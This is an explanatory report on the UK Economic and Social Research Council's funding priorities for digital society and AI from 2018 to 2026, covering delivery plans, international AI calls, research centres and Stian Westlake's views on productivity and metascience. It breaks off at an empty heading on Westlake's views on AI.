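# The Economic and Social Research Council on digital society and AI, 2018 to 2026

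## The council and its 2019 plan under Jennifer Rubin

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) is the main public funder of social science in the United Kingdom. It pays for research, training and shared data, such as long-running household surveys. It belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that contains the seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK. UKRI's *Remit, portfolio and priorities* defines the council's field as 19 disciplines, including economics, psychology, education, management, and science and technology studies.

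Parliament made the ESRC a committee of UKRI in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* (2017), which abolished the separate chartered council of the same name. Under the UK government's *UKRI Framework Document 2025* (2025), the executive chair who heads the council provides leadership in its field, sets priorities within its budget, develops its plans and answers to UKRI's chief executive. The responsible minister appoints the chair, decides overall budgets and strategic priorities, and takes spending decisions above the delegated limits. The Act requires ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle, under which decisions on individual research proposals should follow an evaluation of quality and likely impact, such as peer review. An executive chair can therefore direct money to research on AI and work, but expert reviewers judge the individual proposals. The council also has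 between five and twelve ordinary members. UKRI (2023), in the councils' terms of reference, describes their role as advisory except where it has specifically delegated a power.

A delivery plan is a published statement of the priorities, planned actions and budget of a council, or of UKRI as a whole, for a set period. The Act provides for each council to draft a plan and for UKRI to approve it, with or without changes. The council must then follow it. According to UKRI, an annual plan for the whole organisation had replaced the ESRC's own plan by July 2026.

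The council funds researchers in two main ways. In responsive mode, researchers propose projects on any topic within the council's remit. In a directed call, the council chooses the subject and invites proposals on it. A plan's priorities appear mainly in directed calls, research centres and partnerships with other funders, so the plan may not have influenced a responsive-mode grant to study chatbots.

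Three people have led the council since UKRI began work in 2018. Jennifer Rubin was executive chair until January 2021. Alison Park followed as interim chair, and the council issued its 2022 to 2025 plan under her. Stian Westlake took over in June 2023 and still held the post when Coe interviewed him for *We are a vital part of a nutritious breakfast* (2026). Ministers choose the executive chair, who sets the council's priorities, and the interim was long partly because a minister rejected a candidate. According to Times Higher Education's *Ex-ministerial adviser heads Economic and Social Research Council* (2023), Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, vetoed the economist Jonathan Michie after an independent panel had approved him. A later minister, Michelle Donelan, selected Westlake, who had advised three Conservative science ministers.

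### Technology as a problem of people and behaviour

The ESRC published its *Delivery Plan 2019* in June 2019, together with plans from the other eight UKRI councils. In her foreword, Rubin listed AI and automation with climate change, low productivity and obesity. She argued that all of them "arise from people and behaviour", and that how well the country meets them depends on how individuals, families, communities, firms and public institutions respond. The job of social science was to find out how to give people the "capabilities and resilience" to adapt to rapid change and to manage new technologies.

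On this view, AI is a subject for social science in its own right. Even if an algorithm for sorting job applications works as its engineers intended, its effect on who gets hired will depend on how managers use it, how applicants learn to respond to it and what regulators allow. The same applies to productivity, since a firm gains nothing from software that its staff cannot or will not use. Rubin wrote of harms as well as gains. In the foreword, people adapt to the technology and manage it, but she did not suggest that society might alter its course.

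The foreword was also an argument for funding. UKRI was a year old, its combined budget exceeded £7 billion, and the ESRC's programme for 2019-20 came to £243.3 million, less than 4% of that. The government had promised to raise national spending on research and development to 2.4% of GDP by 2027, and every council had an interest in showing that it could help. The ESRC reported that over 60% of the research questions published by government departments were core social science, and that a further 20% needed substantial input from it. This interest in funding doesn't make Rubin's argument wrong, but it helps explain why her claim is so broad, since every large programme would need social scientists if every large problem were at bottom a problem of behaviour.

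Rubin also gave a more personal reason, which was her surprise as a graduate student at how little systematic connection the research she read had to the work of policymakers, teachers and clinicians. Much of the plan follows from that concern, with its emphasis on designing studies jointly with government, firms and charities. She also defended open-ended work, arguing that nobody can predict what knowledge a country will need or when. The council planned to spend about £39 million on responsive research in 2018-19, or 17% of its budget.

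### "Living with technology"

The council named six priority areas and chose three for more focused investment: productivity, public services and "Living with technology". It named programmes under the first two but none under the technology priority, which suggests that this was the least developed of the three.

The plan's description of the problem lists both benefits and harms. The benefits it lists are better access to information and services, closer international connections, new kinds of social relationship and wider access to global markets. The harms are online bullying, fake news, increased surveillance and growing threats to democratic mechanisms. The passage introduces AI as the leading example of a new technology, but nearly all of these harms were already familiar complaints about the internet and social media. It does not mention job losses, biased automated decisions or who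 is liable when a machine makes a mistake, although researchers studied all three in projects the council later funded.

In the council's account of innovation, new products pass from invention through commercialisation and application to diffusion, and the outcome is uncertain at every stage. Someone has to finance, manage and regulate the process, and the public has to understand a product well enough to judge it. The council therefore argued that social scientists should join engineers and scientists while a technology is still taking shape, so that they could detect harmful effects early and help to develop remedies. It wanted research on "the shaping of technology" and wanted social scientists to "inform the direction of change", which goes further than Rubin's foreword.

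The plan then listed five near-term actions. The council would fund data collection and research on the good and bad effects of innovations and how these differ between social groups. It would fund studies of how new technologies, especially digital ones, were changing life inside and outside work. It would also fund research on management practices, business models, finance and regulation to improve the country's innovation system. It would train social scientists to work in teams with other disciplines across UKRI. Finally, it would support £6.5 million of joint research with Canada and Japan on AI and society, the only one of the five actions with a stated sum.

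These actions have two purposes, to protect people from harm and to speed up innovation. The council wrote of increasing industry's demand for research and making the UK the best place in the world to innovate. The first action combines both purposes, since its stated aim was to ensure that technological change is "socially acceptable". That can mean changing a product until people have good reason to accept it, or finding out how to win acceptance for an unchanged product. The council did not say which purpose should prevail when the two conflict.

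To illustrate the priority, the council described research by Louise Arseneault of King's College London and Martin Knapp of the London School of Economics on how childhood bullying damages health, employment and earnings for decades. The council linked this research to the rise of bullying online. The research is strong, but its data come from a study of people born in 1958, who left school long before the web existed. In 2019 the council could cite excellent long-run data on people, but much less on how digital technology was affecting them.

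### Productivity as a separate priority

The council discussed productivity in more detail under another heading. UK output per hour had grown comparatively well before 2007 but then stagnated, and by the time of the plan it was around 20% below its earlier trend. The council said that finding the causes was arguably the country's biggest economic challenge.

The plan's explanation of where to look for growth matches Rubin's foreword. When manufacturing dominated the economy, growth came largely from better materials and production processes. Services now make up more than 80% of the economy, and in services people and their interactions matter more. The council therefore wanted research on management, skills, motivation, health, regulation and how innovations spread between firms. The plan treats new technology mostly as something that companies adopt well or badly.

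For its 2019-20 programme, the council committed £2 million to research on how productivity relates to management practices and to employees' engagement, health and wellbeing. It also planned to spend £3 million on better ways of measuring productivity, partly because economic activity was becoming more digital. Digital activity is hard to measure because a free online service can save its users hours while adding almost nothing to recorded output. The plan gave no figures for other strands, including research on low-paid sectors that employ many people and possible trials that would randomly assign management and policy changes to firms or places.

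A companion programme, "Transforming working lives", covered the effects of technology on jobs, tasks and skills, as well as workers' rights and the quality of work. Research on AI at work could therefore have fitted under either priority. Under "Living with technology", the council asked how innovations affect people, while under productivity it asked why firms and workers were not getting more out of them.

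### The calls with Japan and Canada

The international funding came first. WiredGov's *UK-Japanese projects to explore effects of AI on society and economy* (2020) reported that six three-year projects began in January 2020, after a joint call by UKRI and the Japanese Science and Technology Agency. The ESRC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council contributed £2.4 million through UKRI's Fund for International Collaboration, and the Japanese agency added ¥180 million.

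All six projects dealt with AI's effects on institutions or daily life. Simon Deakin of Cambridge and Mihoko Sumida of Hitotsubashi University led a study of AI in legal systems. Phillip Morgan of Cardiff and Tatsuhiko Inatani of Kyoto studied liability, including for accidents between people and autonomous vehicles. Ekaterina Hertog of Oxford and Nobuko Nagase of Ochanomizu University set out to predict how far AI could transform unpaid housework, which GDP leaves out. The other teams worked on public and professional involvement in medical AI, on privacy and trust, and on systems in cities that respond to people's emotions. Commenting on the awards, Rubin said there was still much to understand about how to benefit from AI "while ensuring that those benefits are shared widely".

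The Canadian call was larger and less restrictive. It opened in June 2019 with a deadline of 12 September, according to Bournemouth University's *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019). Four UK councils and three Canadian agencies backed it. Each project needed one leader in each country, with equal responsibility. The University of Cambridge's *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019) put the maximum UK grant at £625,000 at full economic cost, of which UKRI would pay 80%, or £500,000.

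Ten projects won funding. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom collaborate on responsible artificial intelligence* (2020) put the investment at about C$5 million and £5 million over three years, while WiredGov's *UK-Canadian projects to support the development of responsible artificial intelligence* (2020) valued the projects at £8.2 million. These figures roughly agree if the £8.2 million includes both countries' funding.

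The list of winners in the Government of Canada's *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) looks quite unlike the Japanese one. Three of the ten addressed plainly social questions:

- gender and ethnic bias in digital hiring and professional networking
- the detection of abusive language online
- autonomous transport for ageing populations

The other seven were wholly or largely about health. One team proposed microrobots that would collect rare stem cells from brain tissue, another used AI to screen materials for medical devices, and a third planned a robot to distract children during painful procedures. Some had a social side. A project on genetic risk scores, for instance, aimed to correct tools that work better for people of European ancestry. Still, the Canadian call mostly funded the application of AI to medicine. That is unsurprising, since the Medical Research Council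 and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council were among the funders, but the plan's phrase "AI and Society" overstates how much of the funding went to the study of society.

Rubin explained her position more fully in her statement on the Canadian awards than she had in January. She said that AI, machine learning and automation raised "social, technical and cultural questions" which the social sciences could help to answer in collaboration with other disciplines. She added that AI research suffered from too little such collaboration, and that links with other disciplines would enrich the mathematical and computational sciences. "Living with technology" also argues, though Rubin's foreword does not, that social scientists belong inside AI research and that their task is wider than helping the public to cope with the results.

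### Public services, productivity and the future of work

The plan also covered digital technology under its public services priority, where the council promised to support a £1 million programme with NordForsk, the Nordic research funder, on digitising the public sector. Researchers would compare countries to learn how governments achieve lasting gains in productivity and effectiveness.

Despite the plan's rhetoric about AI, the council made its largest award of the period for research on productivity and the older puzzle of slow growth. In 2020 it put about £32 million into The Productivity Institute, a consortium of universities with its headquarters in Manchester. That is roughly twice the combined UK funding for the Japanese, Canadian and Nordic programmes and the council's new centre on digital work.

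The centre on digital work is the only investment that the 2019 plan named in advance and that still produces evidence on AI. The council announced the Digital Futures at Work Research Centre, known as Digit, in September 2019 as one of four new centres sharing £25 million. The University of Sussex's *New £8 million research centre to explore how digital technology will impact* (2019) put Digit's grant at £8 million over five years from January 2020. Alliance Manchester Business School, one of the partners, put it at £6.5 million in *Work and Equalities Institute supports new national research centre*. The difference would be consistent with the practice of paying 80% of full economic cost, but neither explained it.

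Jacqueline O'Reilly of Sussex and Mark Stuart of Leeds direct the centre. At the launch, Stuart complained that debate about technology and jobs was "largely speculative", so they set out to collect data, mainly through a survey of employers. The first round ran from November 2021 to June 2022. According to the University of Sussex's *New report on AI at work from the Digital Futures at Work*, 36% of employers had invested in AI-enabled technologies over the previous five years, and only 10% of the rest planned to do so in the next two. The definition was broad, covering industrial robots and cloud computing as well as chatbots and smart assistants. A second round in 2023 drew on 1,150 firms, and *In search of digital transformation* (Stuart, Schulz and Valizade, 2024) found that adoption was still patchy and varied by firm size and sector. It also reported gaps in digital skills and limited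 investment in training, both areas the 2019 plan had set for research.

Adoption has since grown quickly. *Major jump in tech adoption as study finds half of SMEs using*, from the Institute for Social and Economic Research (ISER) at Essex, describes a British Chambers of Commerce survey, with analysis by another ESRC centre. By March 2026, 54% of firms were actively using AI, up from 35% in 2025, 25% in 2024 and 23% in 2023. These figures are not directly comparable with Digit's, because the Chambers counted firms currently using AI, whereas Digit counted past investment in a wider set of technologies. This is probably why Digit's share for 2021-22 is higher than the Chambers' share for 2023. Among the smaller firms using AI in 2026, 95% reported no effect on workforce size over the past year, and most firms (86%) said that job roles had not changed. These are employers' own reports and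 cover a single year, so they cannot establish how AI will affect jobs.

The council renewed Digit for January 2025 to December 2029 with £8.3 million, according to the University of Leeds' *Digit wins new five-year ESRC grant to examine the UK’s digital work*. The new programme includes further rounds of the employer survey to track investment in AI. Its researchers also study why firms do or don't adopt digital technologies, how adoption affects employment, how to narrow differences in skills and pay, and how digital work affects health and the location of jobs.

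## Digital society in the 2022 to 2025 plan

By the time the council replaced its 2019 plan, Rubin had left and ministers had not yet appointed a permanent successor. Alison Park, the interim chair, wrote the foreword to the new strategic delivery plan in September 2022, about five months into the first financial year it covered. The ESRC (2022) chose five priorities for its strategic research in the plan, which covered 2022 to 2025. Digital society came second, after climate change and the environment. The other three were health and social care; security, risk and resilience; and "understanding behaviour".

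The council intended "understanding behaviour" to support the other four. It reasoned that cutting carbon emissions or limiting the harm from a new technology depends on what people and organisations do. It planned a £15 million national capability in behavioural research, a £5.5 million doctoral training centre and a research programme on policy problems. Rubin had left the council by then, but the plan kept her view that technological challenges arise from people and behaviour, and gave it dedicated funding.

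Park's foreword is more general than Rubin's. She listed the "transformative impact of new technologies" with climate change, pandemics and shifts in geopolitics, and argued, like Rubin, that responding to all of these requires understanding human behaviour. She did not mention AI, which the council treated elsewhere in the plan as one of several advancing technologies. She wrote the foreword about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

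### How the wording changed

The passage on digital society reworks "Living with technology" from 2019. In both, the council introduced AI as an example of fast-moving technology, acknowledged its benefits and warned of damage and division. Both lists of harms include online bullying, fake news and threats to democracy. In 2022 the council added mass deskilling, job loss and threats to national security. It also dropped increased surveillance, which is awkward because the plan promised researchers more access to data from social media and commercial transactions.

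The council added quantum computing alongside AI, although none of the four commitments that followed mentions it. It also added the "digital divide". People increasingly need digital skills and access to technology to find work or use public services, so those without them risk falling further behind. This divide is one way in which the effects of innovations differ between social groups, which the council had wanted to understand in 2019.

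More importantly, the ESRC changed what it expected of social scientists. In 2019 it had wanted them to help shape technology as it developed, but in 2022 it described its role as ensuring that social science "guides the adoption of new technologies". Adoption comes late in a product's life. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic system can decide how to train its staff and which patients to use it for, but not what data the developer trained the system on.

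However, one word is weak evidence of a change in policy. Elsewhere in the plan, the council wrote that social science matters at every stage of innovation. On UKRI's *Digital society* web page, last updated in April 2025, the council expressed interest in how technologies are designed and developed as well as adopted. The page also repeats the 2022 sentence about adoption and the list of harms almost unchanged, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

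In 2019 the council had put productivity and technology on the same list of priorities, but the 2022 to 2025 plan placed productivity under the strategic objective "world-class innovation" and digital society under "world-class impacts". The council expected productivity to rise as ideas and people spread between firms, sectors and regions. It planned over £40 million of research on innovation, including The Productivity Institute and a Programme on Innovation and Diffusion, which would survey management practices across countries. The plan therefore mostly separated research on how well firms adopt technology from research on who gains or suffers as a result, although it also promised more research on digital and remote work under digital society.

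### The calls came before the plan

The council made four main commitments under digital society: a research network, a European programme, research on education, and research on "digital futures". It had begun all four before Park wrote the foreword.

The European programme, CHANSE (Collaboration of Humanities and Social Sciences in Europe), came first. It brings together 27 research funders from 24 countries. Its call (UKRI, *Transformations*, 2021) opened on 9 March 2021. The National Science Centre (2022), the Polish agency that coordinates the programme, announced the winners in May 2022.

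The education programme dates back to 13 April 2021, when the council advertised for a director in UKRI's *Education research director opportunity* (2021). Its main research call was open by 8 February 2022, the date of SERA's *Call for funding from the ESRC* (2022), and closed that April. Newcastle University's *ESRC Pre-Announcement Call to Explore People’s Relationships with Digital Technologies* (2021) gave researchers notice of the network call on 13 September 2021, and applications closed on 1 March 2022. The call, UKRI's *Digital Society Network Plus*, describes the Centre for Sociodigital Futures, the main investment in digital futures, as recently announced. The centre launched on 1 May 2022.

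The council placed the network call under "Living with technology" in the 2019 plan, and traced the education programme to that plan in the background notes to UKRI's *Education research director opportunity*. After 2019 it consulted widely on what to fund, and concluded that it should connect scattered research groups, train social scientists in computational methods and support work across disciplines. In *Technology and Inequality*, Joe Ellery, one of the council's portfolio managers, described the digital society priority as a continuation of work over the past few years. But when the network won its grant, UKRI presented the network as a contribution to the 2022 plan. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Digital Good Network* lists the grant under both plans.

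For these programmes, the 2022 plan mostly recorded choices that the council had already made, though early drafts may have guided staff and the published version gathered separate calls under one heading. The technology priority had seemed to lack detail in 2019 because the council had not yet worked out what to fund, and the calls followed roughly two to three years later. The calls for the network, CHANSE and education all opened after Rubin left in January 2021, so Park oversaw the funding of a priority that the council had set under Rubin.

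### The Digital Good Network

The council promised a £5 million programme on people's relationships with digital technologies, led by an interdisciplinary network. But UKRI's *Research to ensure digital technologies work for society* puts the council's contribution at £3.2 million, and the University of Sheffield's *New £4 million Digital Good Network aims to ensure technologies are beneficial* gives a figure of £4 million.

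These sums are compatible. The £4 million is the full economic cost, including overheads, of which the council paid its usual 80%, or £3.2 million. Partners, including Sheffield and Birmingham Museums Trust, added £1.8 million in money, expertise and time, which brings the total to £5 million. The plan's figure may instead come from an earlier version of the call. The University of Oxford's *Digital Society Network Plus* gave the maximum full economic cost as £5 million, whereas Newcastle University's *ESRC Launches Digital Society Network Plus* (2021) gave it as £4 million. Either way, the council paid less than two-thirds of the sum in the plan.

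The call suggested two themes. Under "power and behaviour", researchers would study how much influence services and devices have over people. Under "harnessing technology", they would study how people understand and control technology, and what they trade for it, such as personal data for personalised content. Helen Kennedy at Sheffield, who led the winning team, took a different approach, arguing that researchers had understandably paid more attention to digital harms than to what a good outcome would be. Her network, which runs from November 2022 to 2027, studies what a good digital society looks like and how to reach it, with a focus on equity, sustainability and resilience. It passes on about half of its £4 million to support research, internships, fellowships and training.

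At the launch, the team promised a Digital Good Index that companies and policymakers could use to assess technologies or judge laws such as the Online Safety Bill. *Evaluating the societal outcomes of digital technologies* (Tinsman, Gina and Kennedy, 2025) was more tentative. It described "building blocks" for a good digital society and a set of questions that developers, officials and community groups could ask about a technology, with the people it affects helping to answer. It presented the questions as provisional and invited others to test them over the next two years. Caution is reasonable when people disagree about what "good" means, and Sheffield had said from the start that the index would not be a simple checklist. Still, a regulator comparing two products would find open questions harder to use than a common scale.

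### CHANSE and the limits of a priority

The CHANSE call covered a much wider range of questions, including whether digital interruptions cancel out the time that technology saves, how digital change affects jobs and wages, and how the owners of large platforms control access to knowledge. According to NORFACE's *26 projects awarded funding in the CHANSE Call on Transformations*, teams submitted 366 outline proposals, and 26 projects shared €36 million. UK researchers led nine of the projects and took part in another ten.

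Few of those 19 projects were mainly about AI. Three titles in CHANSE's list of winners refer to algorithms or AI. These projects dealt with automation in welfare, public values in algorithmic systems, and decision-making with quantum AI, and none had a UK team. The UK-led projects covered subjects such as Islam online, gender in work videoconferences, public service media, the history of home heating and the reuse of archaeological data. An international panel chose the winners on the quality of the proposals, so the council did not choose this mix of subjects. The mix does show that a priority that opens with AI may have little effect on what researchers study with the money.

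The council reported its investment in CHANSE as £3.75 million, but UKRI's call listed the UK contribution as €7 million, or about £6 million at the time. The Arts and Humanities Research Council shared the cost, so £3.75 million may be the ESRC's part alone. The call did not break the contribution down by council.

One of the UK-led projects, a study of online conspiracy theories in several European regions, dealt directly with a harm on the council's list. Clare Birchall of King's College London led it, and the university's *REDACT* puts the award at €1.46 million, for November 2022 to October 2025. The team allowed for digital technology having different effects in different places. Stafford (2025), in *New study exposes how conspiracy theories go mainstream across Europe*, reported the study's main finding, that conspiracy theories spread through a feedback loop between news coverage,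 political rhetoric, protest movements and social media algorithms. King's College London's *No silver bullet for combatting spread of conspiracy theories says new research* explains that local history and politics also affect which theories take hold.

The 2022 plan presents fake news as a harm that technology causes, but this finding suggests that the relationship is more complicated. If the researchers are right, changing a platform's algorithm would interrupt only one part of the loop, and a measure that works in Poland could fail in Britain.

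The programme also produced advice for governments. The European Commission's *Examining how digital technologies reshape society and culture* highlights policy briefs from five projects. Three of the projects had UK teams, which worked on logistics, home heating and digital skills.

### Schools and digital futures

The council's education programme, worth up to £6 million, was broader than the plan's description of it as research on the impact of technology in schools. UKRI's *Teaching, learning and uses of technology in UK schools* set two themes, one on the training, supply and retention of teachers and the other on technology, and a project could address either or both. It was the council's first dedicated programme on UK education in more than twenty years.

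Nine projects won £5.3 million in total, according to the University of East Anglia. In its guidance for applicants, the ESRC (2022) had given the £6 million as a full economic cost. If the £5.3 million is also a full economic cost, the council's 80% share was about £4.2 million. The East Anglia team studies how technology could improve teachers' experiences, and the University of Glasgow's project, *Teaching for Digital Citizenship*, deals with digital ethics in the classroom. When the University of Oxford (2022) announced its project on technology in schools that December, Park's accompanying statement covered both themes: how to attract and keep good teachers, and how schools could adopt and benefit from new technologies.

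The council promised research on the societal outcomes of different futures shaped by AI, robotics and virtual reality, but did not say how much it would spend or who would do the research. The Centre for Sociodigital Futures fits the description closely. According to the University of Bristol's *ESRC Centre for Sociodigital Futures*, it has £10 million for five years and studies these technologies and high-performance networks in five areas of life: consuming, caring, learning, moving and organising.

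Susan Halford and Dale Southerton, who lead the centre, start from the premise that nobody can know the future. They argue that researchers can still study claims about the future, because such claims already influence government policy and large investments, such as those in the Metaverse. For example, a government department that expects AI to replace its caseworkers might stop recruiting, which would have consequences even if the software never worked. Their team asks who makes these claims, how people act on them, and which ideas and tools might lead to fairer and more sustainable results.

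This approach is quite different from the council's description, which suggests that researchers will compare the outcomes of several possible futures. Of the four investments, the centre is also the closest to the 2019 idea of shaping technology, because it studies decisions that people make before a product exists.

### The scale of the spending

The three sums in the plan add up to £14.75 million, about 2.5% of the council's £593.1 million budget for the three years. The two sums the council named under "understanding behaviour" add up to £20.5 million.

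The percentage is a rough guide because it omits some spending and overstates some. Adding the £10 million for the Centre for Sociodigital Futures raises it to about 4.2%. That figure still excludes any digital research funded through the responsive-mode schemes, in which the council planned to invest over £40 million a year. The sums in the plan also include money that the council did not pay. Counting only what it paid, £3.2 million for the network and about £4.2 million for education, reduces the original three sums to about £11.2 million, or 1.9% of the budget. Some of the education money went to research on teachers.

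The awards also run past the end of the plan. ERA-LEARN's *Transformations* lists end dates in autumn 2025 for many of the CHANSE projects. In *Blueprints for a good digital society*, Kennedy invited applications for £215,000 of the network's money to fund projects running as late as January 2027.

Under data infrastructure, the council gave another digital programme, Smart Data Research UK, a lifetime allocation of £49.3 million, more than three times the sums named under digital society. The programme aims to give researchers access to new kinds of data, including internet and social media data, commercial transactions, locations, images and sensor readings. Work on it had also begun before the plan. In UKRI's *DigitalFootprints*, which uses the programme's earlier name, the council advertised a fellowship starting in May 2022 to advise on the work and support the case for longer-term funding.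 The council listed the £49.3 million separately from its yearly budget, and the allocation could extend beyond 2025, so it should not be counted in the same percentage.

Much of this data will serve research on other subjects. For example, researchers can use shopping records to study diet and location data to study transport. But the investment also addresses the shortage of data on life online that was evident in the 2019 plan. Researchers can survey people about what they remember doing on a platform, but the company that runs it usually holds the detailed record of what they saw and did there.

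## Stian Westlake on technology, productivity and social science

Westlake had been writing about technology and growth for a decade when he took over the council. According to his official UKRI biography, *Stian Westlake*, he had worked as a consultant at McKinsey, directed policy and research at the innovation foundation Nesta, and run the Royal Statistical Society. He had also written the books *Capitalism Without Capital* (2017) and *Restarting the Future* (2022) with Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London.

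### Intangible investment

Both books are about intangible investment, which is business spending on assets without physical form, such as software, research, design, training and brands. In rich countries this spending has grown for about forty years, while investment in machines, vehicles and buildings has fallen slightly as a share of GDP. Westlake summarised the argument in a 2025 Works in Progress podcast interview, *Stian Westlake on the intangible economy and paying for social science*. He and Haskel think the shift changes how an economy works, because intangible assets differ from physical ones in four ways.

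Suppose a delivery company spends £2 million on software that plans its drivers' routes. The software is scalable: the company can use it in every depot at almost no extra cost, whereas more deliveries require more vans. With ten depots the software costs £200,000 per depot, and with a hundred it costs £20,000. Some of the benefit spills over to competitors, who can copy the features customers see or hire away the programmers. The software also has synergies with other assets, and will save more fuel if the company has good traffic data and well-trained dispatchers. The £2 million is largely a sunk cost, because if the company fails, its bank can sell the vans but will find few buyers for software written for someone else's depots.

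Haskel and Westlake use these properties to explain gaps between firms. A company with a hundred depots can afford much better software than one with ten, and a firm that is good at combining assets gains more from each investment. Weaker firms expect others to capture much of the benefit of their investments, so they invest less and fall further behind. Digit's employer survey found patchy adoption and little investment in training, which is consistent with this explanation but not a test of it.

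The two authors explain slow growth mainly by institutions that suit an older economy. Banks like to lend against assets they can seize, and firms that invest mostly in intangibles have few. Venture capital suits these firms better because investors buy a share of the company, but bank loans remain the usual form of business finance. Synergies and many spillovers are strongest where people meet, so firms want to be in cities such as London, where planning rules restrict building. *Restarting the Future* adds that intangible investment grew more slowly after the financial crisis. The argument needs this slowdown because a shift that took forty years could not alone explain why British productivity stalled so suddenly around 2008.

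Critics of large technology companies argue instead that the leading firms stay ahead because customers find it hard to switch and new competitors cannot get in. Westlake replied in the Works in Progress interview that size is weak evidence of monopoly when software can serve any number of users. Scalability also helps challengers, so he expects one company to hold a vast share of a market for some years and then collapse, as Yahoo did when Google overtook it. He admitted that he could not prove today's leaders would also collapse, and said he would begin to doubt his view if market leaders stopped being replaced. He gave no time limit, which makes the prediction hard to refute, and Google has now led internet search for more than twenty years.

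Some knowledge also scales badly. The presenters said that a restaurant chain is largely recipes and a way of working, yet most chains get worse as they grow. Westlake said this was because cooking is difficult to write down as instructions, and that McDonald's succeeds through a simple menu, a precise process and a lot of equipment. If good management is more like cooking than software, it will spread slowly between firms, which is the problem the council chose to study in 2019.

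### Research spending and flat productivity

In November 2026 Coe asked Westlake why productivity had stayed flat over a decade in which spending on research and development rose. Westlake said he had no strong research-based answer, but his intuition was that growth would have been worse without the spending. He cited Google DeepMind as a success that was "material" even though it had not transformed the economy. He also thought that the benefits of research depend on other conditions. Planning and land use affect how easily businesses can set up to exploit new ideas, and growing businesses need finance.

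These are two of the obstacles in his books. Both lie mostly outside the research system, although he said he spends some of his time at the council on business finance. He concluded that neither UKRI nor any other funding agency would deliver growth on its own. When Coe read a long list of economic benefits from UKRI's strategy, Westlake replied that the organisation really does three things: it funds curiosity-driven research, works with businesses on applied research, and helps companies to start, grow and stay in the country.

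Westlake's intuition is reasonable but very hard to test, because nobody can observe a Britain that spent less on research. If planning and finance are what hold the economy back, a minister might also conclude that the next billion pounds would do more good if spent on housing or transport than on research grants. Westlake's case for research budgets therefore depends partly on showing that funders can get more from the money they already have.

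### The case for metascience

Metascience is research on how research is done, funded and judged. Westlake argued for it on Works in Progress by comparing research projects with vans. A van that costs $20,000 is worth about $20,000, but the value of research projects varies enormously. A few, such as the early work on mRNA vaccines, repay their cost many times over. If better funding methods make such successes more likely, improving those methods may be worth more than increasing the budget.

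It is uncertain whether better methods can do this. For years many scientists regarded mRNA vaccines as a dead end, as Westlake himself said, so expert reviewers might well have rejected the most valuable proposals. The example is good evidence that returns vary, but also that successes are hard to recognise in advance.

The government set up a Metascience Unit in November 2023, with an initial £10 million, to run experiments across UKRI and the science department. Wilsdon (2023), in *Government adoption of metascience can make UK research work better and smarter*, credited Westlake, among others, with an important part in creating it, and expected the ESRC to run the unit's funding line with the department. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports an early result on peer review, in which a measure of reviewer agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7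 with nine. Greater agreement makes funding decisions depend less on chance, but reviewers who agree can still be wrong, and funders already struggle to find three for each application.

Westlake wants UKRI to build up its own analysis as well. RoRI's *Building a Strategic Brain for UK Research* summarises a September 2025 seminar at which he said that UKRI holds decades of data on its grants and uses little of it. He proposed combining these records with outside data to learn, for example, what intellectual property comes out of funded research. Innovation Growth Lab's *Wiring the strategic brain for STI policy* reports that he suggested UKRI and the science department run this work jointly. Sarah Chaytor of University College London, who responded to him at the seminar, asked how confident anyone could be that the most valued outcomes of research can be measured.

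Des Fitzgerald of University College Cork made a more hostile objection, which Wilsdon quoted with some sympathy. Fitzgerald asked to be convinced that metascience was more than science and technology studies, the established social science of research and technology, without its structural and critical analysis. In reply to other queries at the time, Westlake said the new unit did not signal "experimentation purism" and that better data, qualitative research and researchers' own experience mattered too. This answers the worry about narrow methods but not Fitzgerald's complaint about a loss of criticism. A funder that commissions research on itself may prefer studies of how to score proposals to studies of whose interests its funding serves.

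By October 2026 the unit had plans to use AI in judging research. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) covers a paper by Ben Steyn, the unit's co-head, who thinks peer review is slow, costly and subjective, and that citation counts are a poor substitute. He wants to extend earlier work on AI-based indicators of novelty to qualities such as rigour and impact, and to test each indicator before anyone relies on it. This is the unit's policy, and Westlake may not agree with every detail. Chaytor's question applies here because an AI system trained to recognise past success could mark down unusual work, just as human reviewers do.

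### Rigour, pluralism and impact

Westlake also writes a newsletter, Magic Smoke, which he describes as "occasional personal reflections" (Reletter, *Magic Smoke*), so his posts are not council policy. In *Rigour, pluralism, impact* (30 October 2026), he proposed three criteria for judging the health of a field of social science, or of the social sciences as a whole. He did not intend them for single projects, because some of these qualities only appear across many researchers.

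Rigour is how effectively a field seeks the truth, and Westlake divides it into two parts. The static part is whether researchers follow their own methods without fraud or error. The dynamic part is whether they adopt powerful new technologies for gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it. On this definition, researchers who ran flawless surveys of a few hundred graduates would still lack rigour if they ignored linked tax and education records, which show what people earned after each degree.

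The council helps pay for that kind of linked data, and Westlake told Works in Progress that data infrastructure takes up almost a third of its budget. Dynamic rigour gives a reason for this spending and for encouraging social scientists to use AI. But the two parts of rigour can conflict. A researcher who uses a language model to classify thousands of interviews can study far more people, but may not know which answers the model misclassified.

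Westlake compares the output of a field without rigour to the non-fiction shelf of an airport bookshop, where plausible books rest on poor research. His academic example is social psychology in the 2010s, when other researchers could not reproduce many well-known results. He told the podcast that the council does little to fund replication, although the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok had listed replication, data and work that makes findings usable as things that academics neglect and public funders should support.

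Pluralism means that researchers in a field start from different assumptions and interpret evidence differently. Westlake expects a field without it to fall into groupthink, in which weak work that suits the majority escapes criticism and nobody asks unwelcome questions. He argues that pluralism also matters politically, because research funding depends on voters who may not share social scientists' views. He is not troubled by one researcher's strong ideology. In the podcast he said it would hardly matter if all materials scientists were Albanian nationalists, but it would matter if most economic geographers held the same view about how to distribute land.

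It is less clear what a funder should do about this. If the experts who judge proposals under the Haldane principle share the assumptions of their field, their decisions may reinforce the problem. To correct for it, a council would have to consider researchers' opinions, which could threaten academic freedom. At the end of 2023, LSE listed a commitment to academic freedom among Westlake's priorities, along with impact and closer links to the government's longer-term priorities.

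The last criterion is an orientation to impact. Without it, researchers write rigorous papers for one another that are of little use or interest to anyone else. Westlake defines impact broadly to include critical research that changes public debate but not policy. He also notes a conflict with pluralism, since policymakers and the public often want settled science when researchers can offer only disagreement.

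### Westlake on AI

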